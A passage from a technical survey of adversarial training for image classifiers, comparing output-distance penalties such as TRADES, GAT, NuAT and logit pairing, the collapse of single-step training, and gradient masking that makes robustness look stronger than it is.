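The constant $C$ measures how much the true probabilities vary within the ball. Reducing the usual objective helps at first because it lowers the upper bound on SCORE. Once the objective falls below $C$, reducing it further raises the lower bound, and the model becomes smoother than the true probabilities. In a one-dimensional example with $C \approx 0.12$, SCORE started to rise at about that point while the usual objective kept falling, a pattern that looks like robust overfitting. Pang and colleagues show that the TRADES objective always lies within a constant factor of the usual one, so their argument also applies to output-distance penalties.

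The training method replaces the KL divergence with a squared distance between the probabilities. Models trained this way, with a million generated images as extra data, ranked among the best on RobustBench. This is weak evidence for the proposed explanation, because the training objective still compares the output at each neighbour with the label of the original image. The improvement could come from the squared distance alone, which gives less weight than KL to images the model has not yet learned.

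The strength of the objection depends on the size of $C$, which Pang and colleagues can't compute for real datasets. If people see the same object everywhere in the ball, $C$ is close to zero. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) shows that if the ideal predictor is constant in the ball, ordinary and robust training converge to the same model given unlimited data. On that account, robust training loses clean accuracy because the data are finite.

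Kozyra and Reinert argue that penalizing all input directions alike may suppress sensitivity to changes that matter for the task and do too little about directions that lead away from realistic data. Combining their own penalty with a uniform one gave complementary benefits, which suggests that uniform smoothing is incomplete rather than harmful.

### The classes are far enough apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, tested whether a smooth and accurate classifier can exist for standard datasets. They measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between training images with different labels. The ε-balls around two images overlap only if the images are less than 2ε apart, which is about 0.062 at the usual budget. The smallest distance was 0.212 on CIFAR-10 and, after they removed three bad images out of 73,257, 0.094 on SVHN. The distances for MNIST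 and a subset of ImageNet were also well above 2ε.

If every pair of classes is at least $2r$ apart, a robust classifier is easy to write down. For each class $i$, define a score

$$f_i(x) = \frac{1}{r}\,\mathrm{dist}(x, \text{class } i),$$

the distance from $x$ to the nearest possible image of that class, and choose the class with the lowest score. An image's own class has a score of 0 and every other class has a score of at least 2. Moving the image by up to $r$ changes each score by at most 1, so its own class stays at 1 or below and the others at 1 or above. The classifier is therefore accurate, has a small slope and resists every attack up to $r$. For CIFAR-10, $r$ is 0.106, more than three times the usual budget.

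This proves that smoothness and accuracy are compatible in principle, but not that anyone can train such a model. The formula requires the distance to every possible image of a class, and a training set contains only a few thousand of each. The separation condition is also easy to meet, because the ℓ∞ distance is the largest difference at any single pixel value, and two unrelated photographs will nearly always differ by more than 0.2 in at least one.

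Trained networks seem to fall short of this ideal because they generalise poorly. Yang and colleagues found that adversarial training, TRADES and robust self-training gave the smoothest and most robust models, but all three had large gaps between training and test accuracy. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, narrowed the gaps for TRADES and robust self-training. It also improved clean accuracy, robust accuracy and smoothness on test images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also argues that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the role of the amount of training data.

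If finite data is the main cause of the drop in clean accuracy, more data should reduce the drop. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) proves a version of this for linear models, showing that robust self-training on unlabelled inputs reaches a low robust error without raising the error on clean inputs. On CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues raised both clean and robust accuracy by adding half a million images. These results favour finite data over the invariance objection as the main explanation for the drop, at least at a perturbation budget of 8/255.

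### Penalties that let the output change

Two recent methods relax the requirement that outputs stay constant. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter Interpolation Adversarial Training for Robust Image Classification*, argue that matching the logits of clean and attacked images exactly is too strict. They divide each logit vector by its length before comparing:

$$(1-p_y)\left\|\frac{f(x)}{\|f(x)\|_2} - \frac{f(x+\delta)}{\|f(x+\delta)\|_2}\right\|_2^2,$$

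where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class on the clean image. If an attack changes the logits from (4, 2, 0) to (2, 1, 0), the squared distance between them is 5 but this penalty is zero. The model becomes less confident, and its decision stays the same.

Wang and colleagues go further, and want the model's internal response to follow the perturbation. Their definition of robust alignment requires, for every layer $h$ and every μ between 0 and 1,

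$$h(x+\mu\delta) - h(x) = \mu\,\big(h(x+\delta) - h(x)\big).$$

This is local linearity along the line from the image to its adversarial example, applied to every layer instead of the loss. In practice, they approach it by applying their penalty to blended copies of an image and using weaker attacks on some training images.

The weaker attacks were motivated by an experiment on images close to the decision boundary, defined as correctly classified images that an attack of only 0.8/255 can flip. Reducing the training perturbation on these images from 8/255 to 0.8/255 or to zero hardly changed the model's robustness, and a suitable reduction improved clean accuracy. Doing the same to the other images made the model much less robust. One plausible reading is that the model would misclassify the boundary images under attack anyway, so training on them with full-strength perturbations lowers clean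 accuracy without improving robustness.

The table gives the results on ResNet-18 at the best checkpoints, with robust accuracy under AutoAttack. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Study and training | Clean, CIFAR-10 | Robust, CIFAR-10 | Clean, CIFAR-100 | Robust, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: PGD | 84.28% | 46.33% | 58.48% | 23.85% |
| + adversarial logit pairing | 79.74% | 46.13% | 57.29% | 23.57% |
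| + relative logit penalty | 84.77% | 46.60% | 58.88% | 24.82% |
| Wang and colleagues: PGD | 82.92% | 46.74% | 56.56% | 25.02% |
| + Consistency | 83.42% | 47.72% | 58.53% | 25.39% |
| + robust alignment | 83.69% | 47.94% | 58.53% | 25.65% |

Plain logit pairing lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.5 points without improving robustness. The relative penalty avoided this drop, but it improved robustness over plain PGD training by only 0.3 points on CIFAR-10 and 1 point on CIFAR-100. When Liu and colleagues combined the relative penalty with averaging the weights between epochs, robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose to 48.80%, but clean accuracy fell to 80.96%.

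Robust alignment improved both clean and robust accuracy over PGD training. Its lead over Consistency is 0.2 to 0.3 points, about the size of the variation between runs. Adding the method to a stronger recipe on PreActResNet-18 raised clean accuracy from 82.09% to 82.76% and robust accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. These gains are small compared with the gap to ordinary training, which reaches about 95% clean accuracy on the same kind of network.

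### Stable predictions with unstable gradients

An output-distance penalty controls how much the output moves, but the input gradient can still vary a great deal, as it does for the rapid sine wave.

Adversarial training also affects saliency maps, which use the input gradient to highlight the pixels behind a model's decision. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) compared maps from ordinary and adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training concentrated the maps on fewer pixels and made them more stable under random image noise. But the maps did worse on relative output stability, which compares the change in the map with the change in the logits. Lower scores are better, and the score for simple gradient maps rose from 11.03 to 13.12 on Fashion-MNIST, from 2.33 to 2.55 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.74 to 2.88 on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

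Part of this rise may come from the measure, because adversarial training makes the logits change less, so the same change in the map produces a higher score. The improved stability under noise suggests that the gradients didn't become more erratic overall. The result still shows that training for stable predictions doesn't stabilise gradients to the same degree.

Bhusal and colleagues added a filter that blurs the network's early feature maps. This lowered the score to 11.77 on Fashion-MNIST and 2.77 on ImageNette but barely changed it on CIFAR-10, where it was 2.54. For a single-layer model, they prove that the change in the gradient is at most the product of the activation function's largest second derivative, the squared length of the weight vector and the distance between the inputs. Low curvature therefore guarantees a stable gradient, which constant outputs do not. *Improving Adversarial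 Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* also links lower input curvature to explanations that are harder to manipulate. Developers who need stable gradients thus have a reason to penalise curvature or gradient distance, even where penalising logit distance gives more robust predictions.

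## Output distance and the collapse of single-step training

AdvLC's good single-step results don't show whether an output-distance penalty can prevent catastrophic overfitting, because Li and Spratling added it to NoiseAug, whose random noise already prevents the collapse at 8/255. Most single-step penalties save computation by taking their neighbour from the training attack, which is a problem because the collapse happens when the one-step attack stops finding harmful points.

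### Agreement at one point

The two-pixel image from the first section shows how such a penalty can fail. Let ε = 1 and let the output change by

$$\delta_1 + \delta_2 - c\,\delta_1\delta_2,$$

where $c$ sets the amount of curvature. FGSM picks the corner (1, 1) whatever $c$ is, so the squared output distance there is $(2-c)^2$. With no curvature the penalty is 4. With $c = 2$ it is zero, although the corner (1, −1) still raises the output by 2. An attacker can gain exactly 2 in both cases, so training can remove the whole penalty by bending the function and end up no more robust.

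A label loss on the FGSM example is worse in this respect. If the output is the loss, the label loss keeps falling as $c$ rises past 2, while the squared distance starts to rise again. The distance therefore limits how far the model can raise $c$, but doesn't prevent the initial increase.

A random start helps. Suppose each pixel first moves up or down by ½, and the attack then takes a full step along the gradient's sign and projects the result back onto the ball. With $c = 2$, the output changes by 0.5 from two of the four starting points and by 1.5 from the other two, so the average penalty is 1.25 instead of zero. But a real image has thousands of inputs, and a network can bend in many more ways between the points a one-step attack reaches.

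### GAT and NuAT

Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues (2020), in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, introduced guided adversarial training (GAT), which penalises the squared distance between the softmax probabilities at an image and at a one-step adversarial example. Each update goes as follows:

1. Add noise to the image, moving each pixel value up or down by a fixed amount (half the budget on CIFAR-10).
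2. Take one step of size ε along the sign of the gradient of the label loss plus λ times the squared distance, and pull the result back into the epsilon-ball. In every second update, leave the distance out of this step to make the examples more varied.
3. Update the weights on
$$L(x, y) + \lambda\,\|p(\tilde x) - p(x)\|_2^2,$$
where $\tilde x$ is the attacked image and $p$ gives the probabilities.

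As in TRADES, the label loss applies only to the clean image. Sriramanan and colleagues justify the penalty with a bound in which the model's local Lipschitz constant depends on the largest output distance over all adversarial examples in the ball. Training measures the distance at only one of these examples, so the argument depends on how close the one-step attack comes to finding the largest distance.

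NuAT (nuclear-norm adversarial training) keeps this structure but compares logits, and compares them for a whole batch at once. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, in *Towards Efficient and Effective Adversarial Training*, stack the logits of the clean images in a matrix $Z$, with one row per image and one column per class, and those of the attacked images in a matrix $\tilde Z$. The objective is

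$$L(X, Y) + \lambda\,\|\tilde Z - Z\|_*,$$

where the nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. Two images and two classes are enough to show how this differs from a squared distance. If the attack changes the first logit of both images by 2, the nuclear norm is $\sqrt 8 \approx 2.8$. If it changes the first logit of one image and the second logit of the other by 2, the norm is 4. The sum of squares is 8 in both cases. The nuclear norm thus penalises changes more when they differ from image to image. Sriramanan and colleagues argue that GAT's distance holds the output still in every direction alike, which costs accuracy, and that the nuclear norm smooths only where necessary.

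Both methods use random noise only to choose where the one-step attack starts. The attack then searches for a neighbour with a high label loss, a large output distance, or both.

The table gives the results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 from the NuAT experiments.

| Training | Clean, ResNet-18 | AutoAttack, ResNet-18 | Clean, WideResNet-34 | AutoAttack, WideResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, random start | 82.83% | 43.12% | 82.05% | 43.10% |
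| GAT | 80.49% | 47.30% | 85.17% | 50.12% |
| NuAT | 81.01% | 49.24% | 85.30% | 50.81% |
| NuAT, averaged weights | 82.21% | 50.75% | 85.29% | 53.36% |
| Ten-step PGD | 81.12% | 48.75% | 86.07% | 52.19% |
| TRADES | 81.47% | 49.06% | 85.48% | 53.80% |

FGSM with a random start collapses on the larger network, so it gains nothing from the extra capacity. Both penalties let single-step training use that capacity. On ImageNet at 4/255, NuAT with averaged weights had 35.42% accuracy under a strong 100-step attack, compared with 27.44% for FGSM with a random start.

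GAT's lead over PGD training depends on the baseline. In the original GAT experiments, PGD training reached only 44.57% on ResNet-18, almost 3 points below GAT, but GAT trails the stronger PGD baseline in the table. NuAT's lead over GAT is hard to attribute to the nuclear norm alone, because NuAT also uses a different learning-rate schedule. Li and Spratling likewise found no clear advantage for the nuclear norm over the squared distance.

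NuAT doesn't rule out the collapse even at 8/255. Sriramanan and colleagues acknowledge that it becomes less stable on large networks and long schedules, and they trained the WideResNet for only 55 epochs, compared with 200 for PGD. Their hybrid version switches to a two-step attack when the training loss on clean images suddenly drops. With the equivalent of five extra epochs, it raised robust accuracy from 50.81% to 51.58%.

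### Larger budgets

de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues (2022), in *Make Some Noise*, trained GAT and NuAT with their default settings at budgets up to 16/255. They also added each penalty to their own method, N-FGSM, the relative of NoiseAug with noise of up to 2ε. The figures are averages over three runs on CIFAR-10 with PreActResNet-18, and robust accuracy is under 50-step PGD with ten restarts.

| Training | 8/255 | 10/255 | 12/255 | 16/255 | Clean, 16/255 |
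|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAT | 50.98% | 43.34% | 14.93% | 1.25% | 82.17% |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 34.35% | 17.54% | 3.29% | 80.10% |
| N-FGSM | 48.12% | 41.56% | 36.43% | 27.67% | 63.18% |
| N-FGSM + GAT penalty | 51.80% | 44.97% | 38.71% | 27.87% | 65.48% |
| N-FGSM + NuAT penalty | 51.12% | 44.62% | 38.24% | 29.19% | 52.79% |

GAT collapses starting at 12/255 and NuAT starting at 10/255. NuAT's standard deviation of 9 points at 10/255 suggests that some runs collapsed and others didn't. GAT's clean accuracy confirms its collapse. It falls from 76.75% at 8/255 to 73.71% at 10/255, as expected when training gets harder, then jumps to 80.44% at 12/255.

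Without a penalty, FGSM collapses at 8/255 in the same set-up, so the penalties postpone the collapse rather than prevent it. A heavier penalty might postpone it further, since de Jorge and colleagues kept the default settings, which the penalties' developers had tuned for 8/255.

When the penalties are combined with N-FGSM, the collapse disappears at every budget tested. At 8/255 they also raise robust accuracy by 3 to 4 points but lower clean accuracy somewhat. The gain shrinks as the budget grows, and at 16/255 the NuAT penalty raises robust accuracy by 1.5 points and lowers clean accuracy by 10. The noise prevents the collapse, and the penalties add robustness when the noise has made the one-step attack reliable.

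The amount of noise has to match the size of the step. With noise of up to ε, a step of 1.25ε gave 49.68% robust accuracy, and a step of 1.5ε gave zero. Clipping the result back into the ε-ball also hurt, because it undoes part of the FGSM step and leaves the perturbation closer to pure noise. The squared length of N-FGSM's perturbation is on average 2.33 times that of plain FGSM's, so N-FGSM, like NoiseAug, doesn't work by shortening the perturbation.

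N-FGSM matched GradAlign's accuracy under AutoAttack (44.36% vs. 44.11% at 8/255, 19.0% vs. 18.4% at 16/255) in about a third of the training time. GradAlign also needed more tuning, since its default penalty weight for 8/255 no longer prevented the collapse when de Jorge and colleagues trained for longer.

### Comparing a one-step attack with a multi-step attack

If the problem is that a model can satisfy the penalty at the one-step example alone, the obvious fix is to compare that example with one from a stronger attack. Vivek and Babu (2020), in *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training*, tracked the distance between the logits on FGSM examples and on examples from an iterative attack. The distance stayed small throughout PGD training, but in FGSM training it started small and grew sharply once the model began to mask its gradients.

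Their first method, SAT-R1, penalises that distance:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^m L(x^i_{\text{FGSM}}, y^i) + \frac{\lambda}{k}\sum_{j=1}^k \big\|z(x^j_{\text{FGSM}}) - z(x^j_{\text{iter}})\big\|_2^2.$$

Here $m$ is the batch size, $z$ gives the logits, and $k$ is the number of images that also get an iterative attack. In the two-pixel example with $c = 2$, an iterative attack that reaches (1, −1) gives a squared output distance of 4, while the output distance between the clean image and the FGSM example is zero. On a linear function, both attacks reach the same point and the penalty vanishes, so only the label loss constrains the slope.

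Applying the iterative attack to one image per batch ($k = 1$) is enough to prevent the collapse. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, this gave 88.76% accuracy under 100-step PGD. Without the penalty, training on the same extra example gave 0.97%, and at least 40% of each batch had to come from the iterative attack before robustness improved much. One image is enough because the collapse affects nearly all images at about the same time, so any one of them can reveal it.

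A second method, SAT-R2, replaces the iterative attack with FGSM from a random start and compares the two one-step examples for every image. The CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 use a WideResNet and 20-step PGD.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 94.04% | 0.01% |
| SAT-R1, one iterative example per batch | 84.68% | 46.81% |
| SAT-R2, two one-step examples | 83.51% | 49.07% |
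| PGD | 86.30% | 47.92% |
| TRADES | 86.92% | 49.92% |

Both penalties stop the collapse at this budget and bring single-step training close to PGD. SAT-R2 does at least as well as SAT-R1, so the multi-step neighbour wasn't essential here. Vivek and Babu didn't use AutoAttack. Sriramanan and colleagues did, on a ResNet-18 trained with an earlier version of the SAT-R2 penalty, and measured 43.72%, only 0.6 points above FGSM with a random start. Part of SAT-R2's score may therefore come from a weak test. Nobody seems to have tested SAT-R1 at the larger budgets where GAT and NuAT fail, which is where a multi-step neighbour should help most.

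SAT-R1 adds little computation in total, since only one image gets the extra attack steps. But those steps must run one after another, and Vivek and Babu rank SAT-R1 as the slowest of their methods.

### Linearity is probably not necessary

GradAlign and ELLE are based on the observation that local linearity breaks down when training collapses. Sivashankar and Selvam (2022), in *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting*, asked whether this breakdown always leads to collapse. They trained a five-layer network on CIFAR-10 with FGSM at 16/255, with and without GradAlign's penalty, and measured robustness with ten-step PGD.

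With the penalty, local linearity stayed high and robustness never fell. Without it, robustness kept rising for a while after linearity had dropped a long way. Robustness then declined and later recovered, even though linearity was almost zero by then. Sivashankar and Selvam conclude that high local linearity may be enough to prevent the collapse but isn't necessary.

The experiment used a network far weaker than a ResNet and only 1,000 test images, and ten-step PGD can overstate the robustness of a model whose gradients point in unrelated directions. But the conclusion agrees with the results for the rapid sine wave and logistic regression, where curvature did no harm. Allowing some curvature is therefore not in itself a flaw in an output-distance penalty.

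### Overfitting to one step size

More recently, *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) took a model that had collapsed during FGSM training at 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM steps of other sizes. Accuracy stayed high at 6/255 but dropped sharply at 2/255, which the paper calls epsilon overfitting. This is the two-pixel failure along a single line, since the model's output is right at the end of the training step but wrong partway there.

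They also propose an early warning, PertAlign. It is the cosine between the input gradient at the point where the attack starts and the input gradient at the finished adversarial example:

$$\cos\big(\nabla L(x+\eta),\ \nabla L(x+\eta+\delta)\big).$$

PertAlign compares gradients along the direction of the attack, where curvature is harmful, whereas GradAlign uses a random second point. PertAlign also needs almost no extra computation, because the attack already computes the first gradient and the weight update produces the second if backpropagation continues one layer further, to the input.

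In one FGSM run, PertAlign and the GradAlign cosine both began to fall at about batch 3775, roughly 50 batches before FGSM and PGD accuracy visibly separated. The KL divergence that TRADES penalises and ELLE's linearity error changed later. This fits the earlier calculation that curvature has little effect on output distances until the curvature is strong. But a single run is weak evidence, and a measure that changes late can still work as a penalty, as ELLE's does.

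SORA itself uses no penalty and adjusts the step size. If the loss is quadratic along the sign direction $s = \mathrm{sign}(g)$, its highest point lies at a distance

$$\alpha^* = \frac{\alpha_0}{1 - s^\top g'/\|g\|_1},$$

where $g'$ is the gradient after a step of $\alpha_0$. In the two-pixel example with $c = 2$ this gives ½, which is where the output peaks on the way to (1, 1). SORA estimates the ratio from earlier batches, caps $\alpha^*$ at 2ε, and gives every pixel value its own random step between 0 and $\alpha^*$.

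On CIFAR-10 the formula almost always returned the maximum, so any benefit there must come mainly from the random step sizes. PathMNIST, a set of medical images with fine textures, is a harder test.

| Training | Clean, PathMNIST | AutoAttack, PathMNIST | Clean, ImageNet-100 | AutoAttack, ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

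N-FGSM's noise prevented every collapse in the CIFAR-10 table above, but it does not prevent collapse on PathMNIST. Teymourian and colleagues ran every method with one fixed configuration across datasets. They say a search found no settings for the earlier methods that worked on PathMNIST without much worse results on other datasets. ELLE stayed robust on PathMNIST but took much more time or memory. Keeping SORA's step size fixed instead of adapting it cut robust accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%.

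### Drifting weights

Tramèr and colleagues argued that single-step training collapses because a sharply curved loss gives the model a low training loss, so training moves towards it. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, disputes that the low loss makes training move that way. Pan retrained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM and saved the weights every 100 batches, along with their exponential moving average, a running average that favours recent values. Between two neighbouring checkpoints, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. With the averaged weights, PGD accuracy stayed between 44% and 46% throughout.

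Pan then followed a straight line from the averaged weights to the collapsed ones. Along that line, robust accuracy lost 69% to 77% of its value, while the training loss stayed within 7.5% of its starting level and was no lower at the end. On this account, training noise moves the weights into the collapse, and the training loss pushes them neither toward it nor away from it.

The flat training loss is hard to reconcile with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's run, where accuracy under FGSM doubled during the collapse. Such a rise should lower an FGSM training loss considerably. Pan's checkpoints cover only a few epochs around the collapse, so the loss may fall later. The measurements still support the narrower claim that training loss is a poor warning sign of collapse.

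For output-distance penalties, the most telling result concerns Pan's own base method. It combines both kinds of penalty, with clean logits $z_c$ and attacked logits $z_a$ for each image, stacked as $Z_c$ and $Z_a$ for a batch of $B$ images:

$$L(z_c, y) + \frac{\gamma}{B}\,\|Z_c - Z_a\|_* + \mu\,\|z_c - z_a\|_2^2.$$

The neighbour again comes from a one-step attack with a random start. Even with two penalties, half of the CIFAR-10 runs collapsed at 8/255. The squared distance alone was stable but less robust, and the nuclear norm alone failed on the harder datasets at the same strength. (Pan describes the nuclear norm as discouraging logit changes that concentrate in a few directions. The two-image example above shows that it favours them.)

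To recover from the collapse, Pan measures the model's accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images after each epoch, and resets the weights to their moving average if accuracy has fallen too far below its best value. With this reset, none of the runs ended in a collapse. The same reset fails for plain FGSM training, where the average eventually drifts as well. So although the penalties don't prevent the collapse, they seem to keep the averaged weights robust enough to return to.

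Pan tested the guarded method under the protocol of the FastAT Benchmark, in which Pan and Yao compare 21 fast methods, and took the other methods' scores from the benchmark's released results. The guarded method reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100 it reached 27.15%, compared with 26.64% for the strongest other fast method and 26.90% for multi-step training, and it took roughly half as long to train as the multi-step method. On Tiny-ImageNet it led the other fast methods by 0.59 points. These margins are small, but they put a method built on output distances ahead of the other fast methods, with robustness close to that of multi-step training. The method takes more compute than FGSM because every update needs three forward passes. Pan tried to eliminate the pass on the clean images but found no way that worked.

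## False robustness: when the penalty hides gradients

Training can lower an output-distance penalty by making the search for the neighbour stop at a point where the output has barely changed. This can happen with a multi-step search as well as with FGSM. The loss surface becomes jagged, and adversarial examples remain where the training attack can't reach them.

### Ripples that trap an attack

A faint ripple on a steep line is enough to produce this failure. Let the margin at distance δ be

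$$m(\delta) = 1 - 50\delta - 0.1\sin(1000\delta).$$

The ripple never changes the margin by more than 0.1. At the edge of the ball, 8/255 away, the margin is about −0.56, so the attacker still wins. But the slope is now $-50 - 100\cos(1000\delta)$, which has the wrong sign for a third of every wave.

Suppose ten-step PGD starts at the image and takes steps of 2/255. It moves to 2/255, then to 4/255, where the gradient points back. It alternates between those two points for the remaining steps, and the lowest margin it finds is 0.21, so the model looks robust.

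Without the ripple, PGD would reach the edge and the squared change in the margin would be 2.46. With the ripple, PGD ends at 4/255 and the squared change is 0.62. Training can thus remove three quarters of the penalty without making the model any safer. (The earlier function 0.01 sin(1000δ) also has misleading gradients, but it has no slope underneath for an attacker to exploit.)

A better attack gets past the ripple easily. One step of 8/255 reaches the edge, and about 15% of random starting points lie beyond δ = 0.022, where the margin is always negative. In thousands of dimensions, a random start is almost never adversarial by itself, but some starts lead to an adversarial example and others get stuck, so trying many still helps.

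### Adversarial pairing, clean pairing and logit squeezing

The best-known case began with Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They argued that adversarial training teaches a model to label an attacked photograph of a cat as a cat, but gives it no sign that the attacked photograph resembles one particular original. They proposed three penalties on the logits $f(x)$ of a batch of $m$ images:

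- Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) compares each image with its own attacked copy $\tilde x_i$:
$$\frac{\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\|f(x_i)-f(\tilde x_i)\|_2^2.$$
- Clean logit pairing (CLP) compares random pairs of unaltered images, which usually belong to different classes:
$$\frac{2\lambda}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m/2}\|f(x_i)-f(x_{i+m/2})\|_2^2.$$
- Logit squeezing (LSQ) compares nothing and penalises the size of the logits, $\lambda\|f(x_i)\|_2$.

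Kannan and colleagues meant CLP as a control, to test what pairing does when the pairs don't involve attacks. To their surprise, it gave high accuracy under PGD. They guessed that it was making the logits smaller, and tried LSQ to test this. Neither penalty needs an attack during training, so both add little computation. On MNIST, LSQ had 86.4% accuracy under PGD, compared with 93.2% for PGD training. On SVHN, CLP had 39.1%, compared with 44.4% for PGD training. The best CLP results also needed Gaussian noise on the training images, and on MNIST the noise alone gave about 25%.

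The ImageNet claim concerned ALP only. The attacks had a budget of 16/255 and were targeted, meaning they pushed the image towards one chosen wrong class. The best earlier method had 1.5% accuracy. PGD training on a mixture of clean and attacked images had 3.9%, and adding ALP raised this to 27.9%, or 30.2% with a larger network. Kannan and colleagues took the worst result over a suite of attacks, but none took more than ten steps.

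### What stronger attacks left

Four months later, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, attacked an ALP model that Kannan and colleagues had released. They ran the released evaluation code with 100 PGD steps instead of the default 20, and accuracy fell sharply. They then wrote their own PGD attack and ran it for up to 1,000 steps. At 16/255, the model's accuracy was 0.1% under untargeted attacks and 0.6% under targeted attacks, which produced the chosen wrong class 98.6% of the time.

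Plots of the loss around test images suggest why the short attacks failed. On the ALP model, the loss was sometimes lower and bumpier close to the image than on an ordinary model. PGD still succeeded there, but it needed more steps.

The comparison with 27.9% isn't exact. Kannan and colleagues acknowledged the result but said their published figures came from other models, which they had not released. Engstrom and colleagues tested ALP on only one ImageNet model and did not test the two methods that need less computation.

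Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018) filled most of that gap in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*. They trained CLP and LSQ models from scratch, since none were public, and searched over PGD's step size and number of steps before running the attack from many random starts. On MNIST, they went from the default 40 steps of 2.55/255 with one start to 200 steps of 50/255 with 10,000 starts. On CIFAR-10, they went from 10 steps of 2/255 to 400 steps of 4/255 with 100 starts.

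CLP and LSQ lost almost all of their apparent robustness. On MNIST, accuracy fell from 62.4% to 4.1% for CLP and from 70.6% to 5.0% for LSQ. On CIFAR-10 at 16/255, it fell from 2.8% to 0.0% for CLP and from 27.0% to 1.7% for LSQ. On Tiny ImageNet, both ended below 1%. The accuracy of another released ALP model, fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, fell from 31.8% to 3.6%.

ALP did better when added to adversarial training. The table gives accuracy under the strongest PGD attack, with a budget of 0.3 on MNIST (on a 0-to-1 scale) and 16/255 on the other two datasets, twice the usual budget for CIFAR-10.

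| Images in the label loss | ALP | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean only | Yes | 88.9% | 10.7% | 0.8% |
| Half clean, half attacked | No | 88.2% | 7.3% | 9.4% |
| Half clean, half attacked | Yes | 89.9% | 10.5% | 13.5% |
| Attacked only | No | 88.0% | 6.7% | 16.3% |
| Attacked only | Yes | 85.7% | 6.4% | 16.5% |

ALP raised accuracy by 1.7 to 4.1 points when half of the label loss was on clean images, but changed it by between −2.3 and +0.2 points when all of the label loss was on attacked images. So the penalty seems to make up for attacked images missing from the label loss, and to do little otherwise. Each figure comes from 1,000 test images, so the smaller differences may be noise.

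Later results are also mixed. Li and Spratling's AdvLC made PGD training slightly more robust, but plain pairing did not in Liu and colleagues' tests. Pairing with adversarial examples can bring a real gain of a few points, far less than the sevenfold improvement first reported on ImageNet.

A jagged loss surface doesn't prove that a model's robustness is false. On the MNIST model trained with ALP but without attacked images in its label loss, the loss had a local maximum at the input image, yet the model withstood an attack with 10,000 restarts about as well as the adversarially trained models did. Mosbach and colleagues leave open whether ALP's remaining gain is robustness or a distortion of the loss surface that even their attack missed.

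### How much comes from smaller logits

Pairing two sets of logits also shrinks them. Summers and Dinneen (2019), in *Improved Adversarial Robustness via Logit Regularization Methods*, show this by multiplying out the ALP penalty:

$$\|f(x)-f(\tilde x)\|_2^2 = \|f(x)\|_2^2 - 2f(x)^\top f(\tilde x) + \|f(\tilde x)\|_2^2.$$

Only the middle term compares the two outputs, and the other two are logit squeezing. Multiplying all logits by a factor γ multiplies the penalty by γ², so the penalty always pushes γ towards zero. The cross-entropy loss counteracts this, because a model can't fit the labels if its logits are all equal. On CIFAR-10, the variance of the logits was 8.31 after PGD training and 4.02 with ALP.

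To find out how much of ALP's benefit came from shrinking the logits, Summers and Dinneen added logit squeezing to PGD training. This recovered slightly more than half of ALP's gain against a ten-step PGD attack. Adding squeezing to ALP made the model worse at every strength they tried, presumably because ALP already squeezes enough. They then used separate terms for pairing and logit size, and combined them with label smoothing and training on blends of two images. Label smoothing lowers the target probability of the correct class from 1 and spreads the difference over the other classes. They call the combination LRM.

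The longer PGD attack changed almost nothing for the three models that trained on attacked images. SPSA, which estimates the slope from loss values instead of backpropagating, changed the picture:

| Training, CIFAR-10 | Clean | 20-step PGD | 1,000-step PGD | SPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing, clean images only | 86.9% | 34.4% | 7.2% | 8.9% |
| PGD | 75.8% | 45.3% | 45.2% | 45.4% |
| PGD + ALP | 74.0% | 48.5% | 48.3% | 46.1% |
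| LRM | 68.5% | 51.0% | 51.1% | 47.9% |

Under SPSA, ALP's lead over PGD training shrinks from about 3 points to 0.7, or seven of the 1,000 images in the SPSA test. Summers and Dinneen conclude that ALP and LRM probably mask gradients in a way that even 1,000 PGD steps don't reveal. This weakens their estimate that squeezing recovers half of the gain, because they measured it with ten-step PGD and the gain may have been largely illusory. LRM keeps a lead of 2.5 points but loses 7 points of clean accuracy.

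In *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*, Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) made a much stronger claim for small logits. They said that logit squeezing or label smoothing, combined with Gaussian noise on the training images, could match or beat adversarial training without any attacked images. They started from the ratio in Finlay and Oberman's bound, the logit gap divided by its slope, and left out the linearisation error. Adversarially trained networks had a smaller gap than ordinary ones, but their slope was smaller by an even larger factor, so the ratio was higher. They asked whether shrinking the logits directly would have the same effect.

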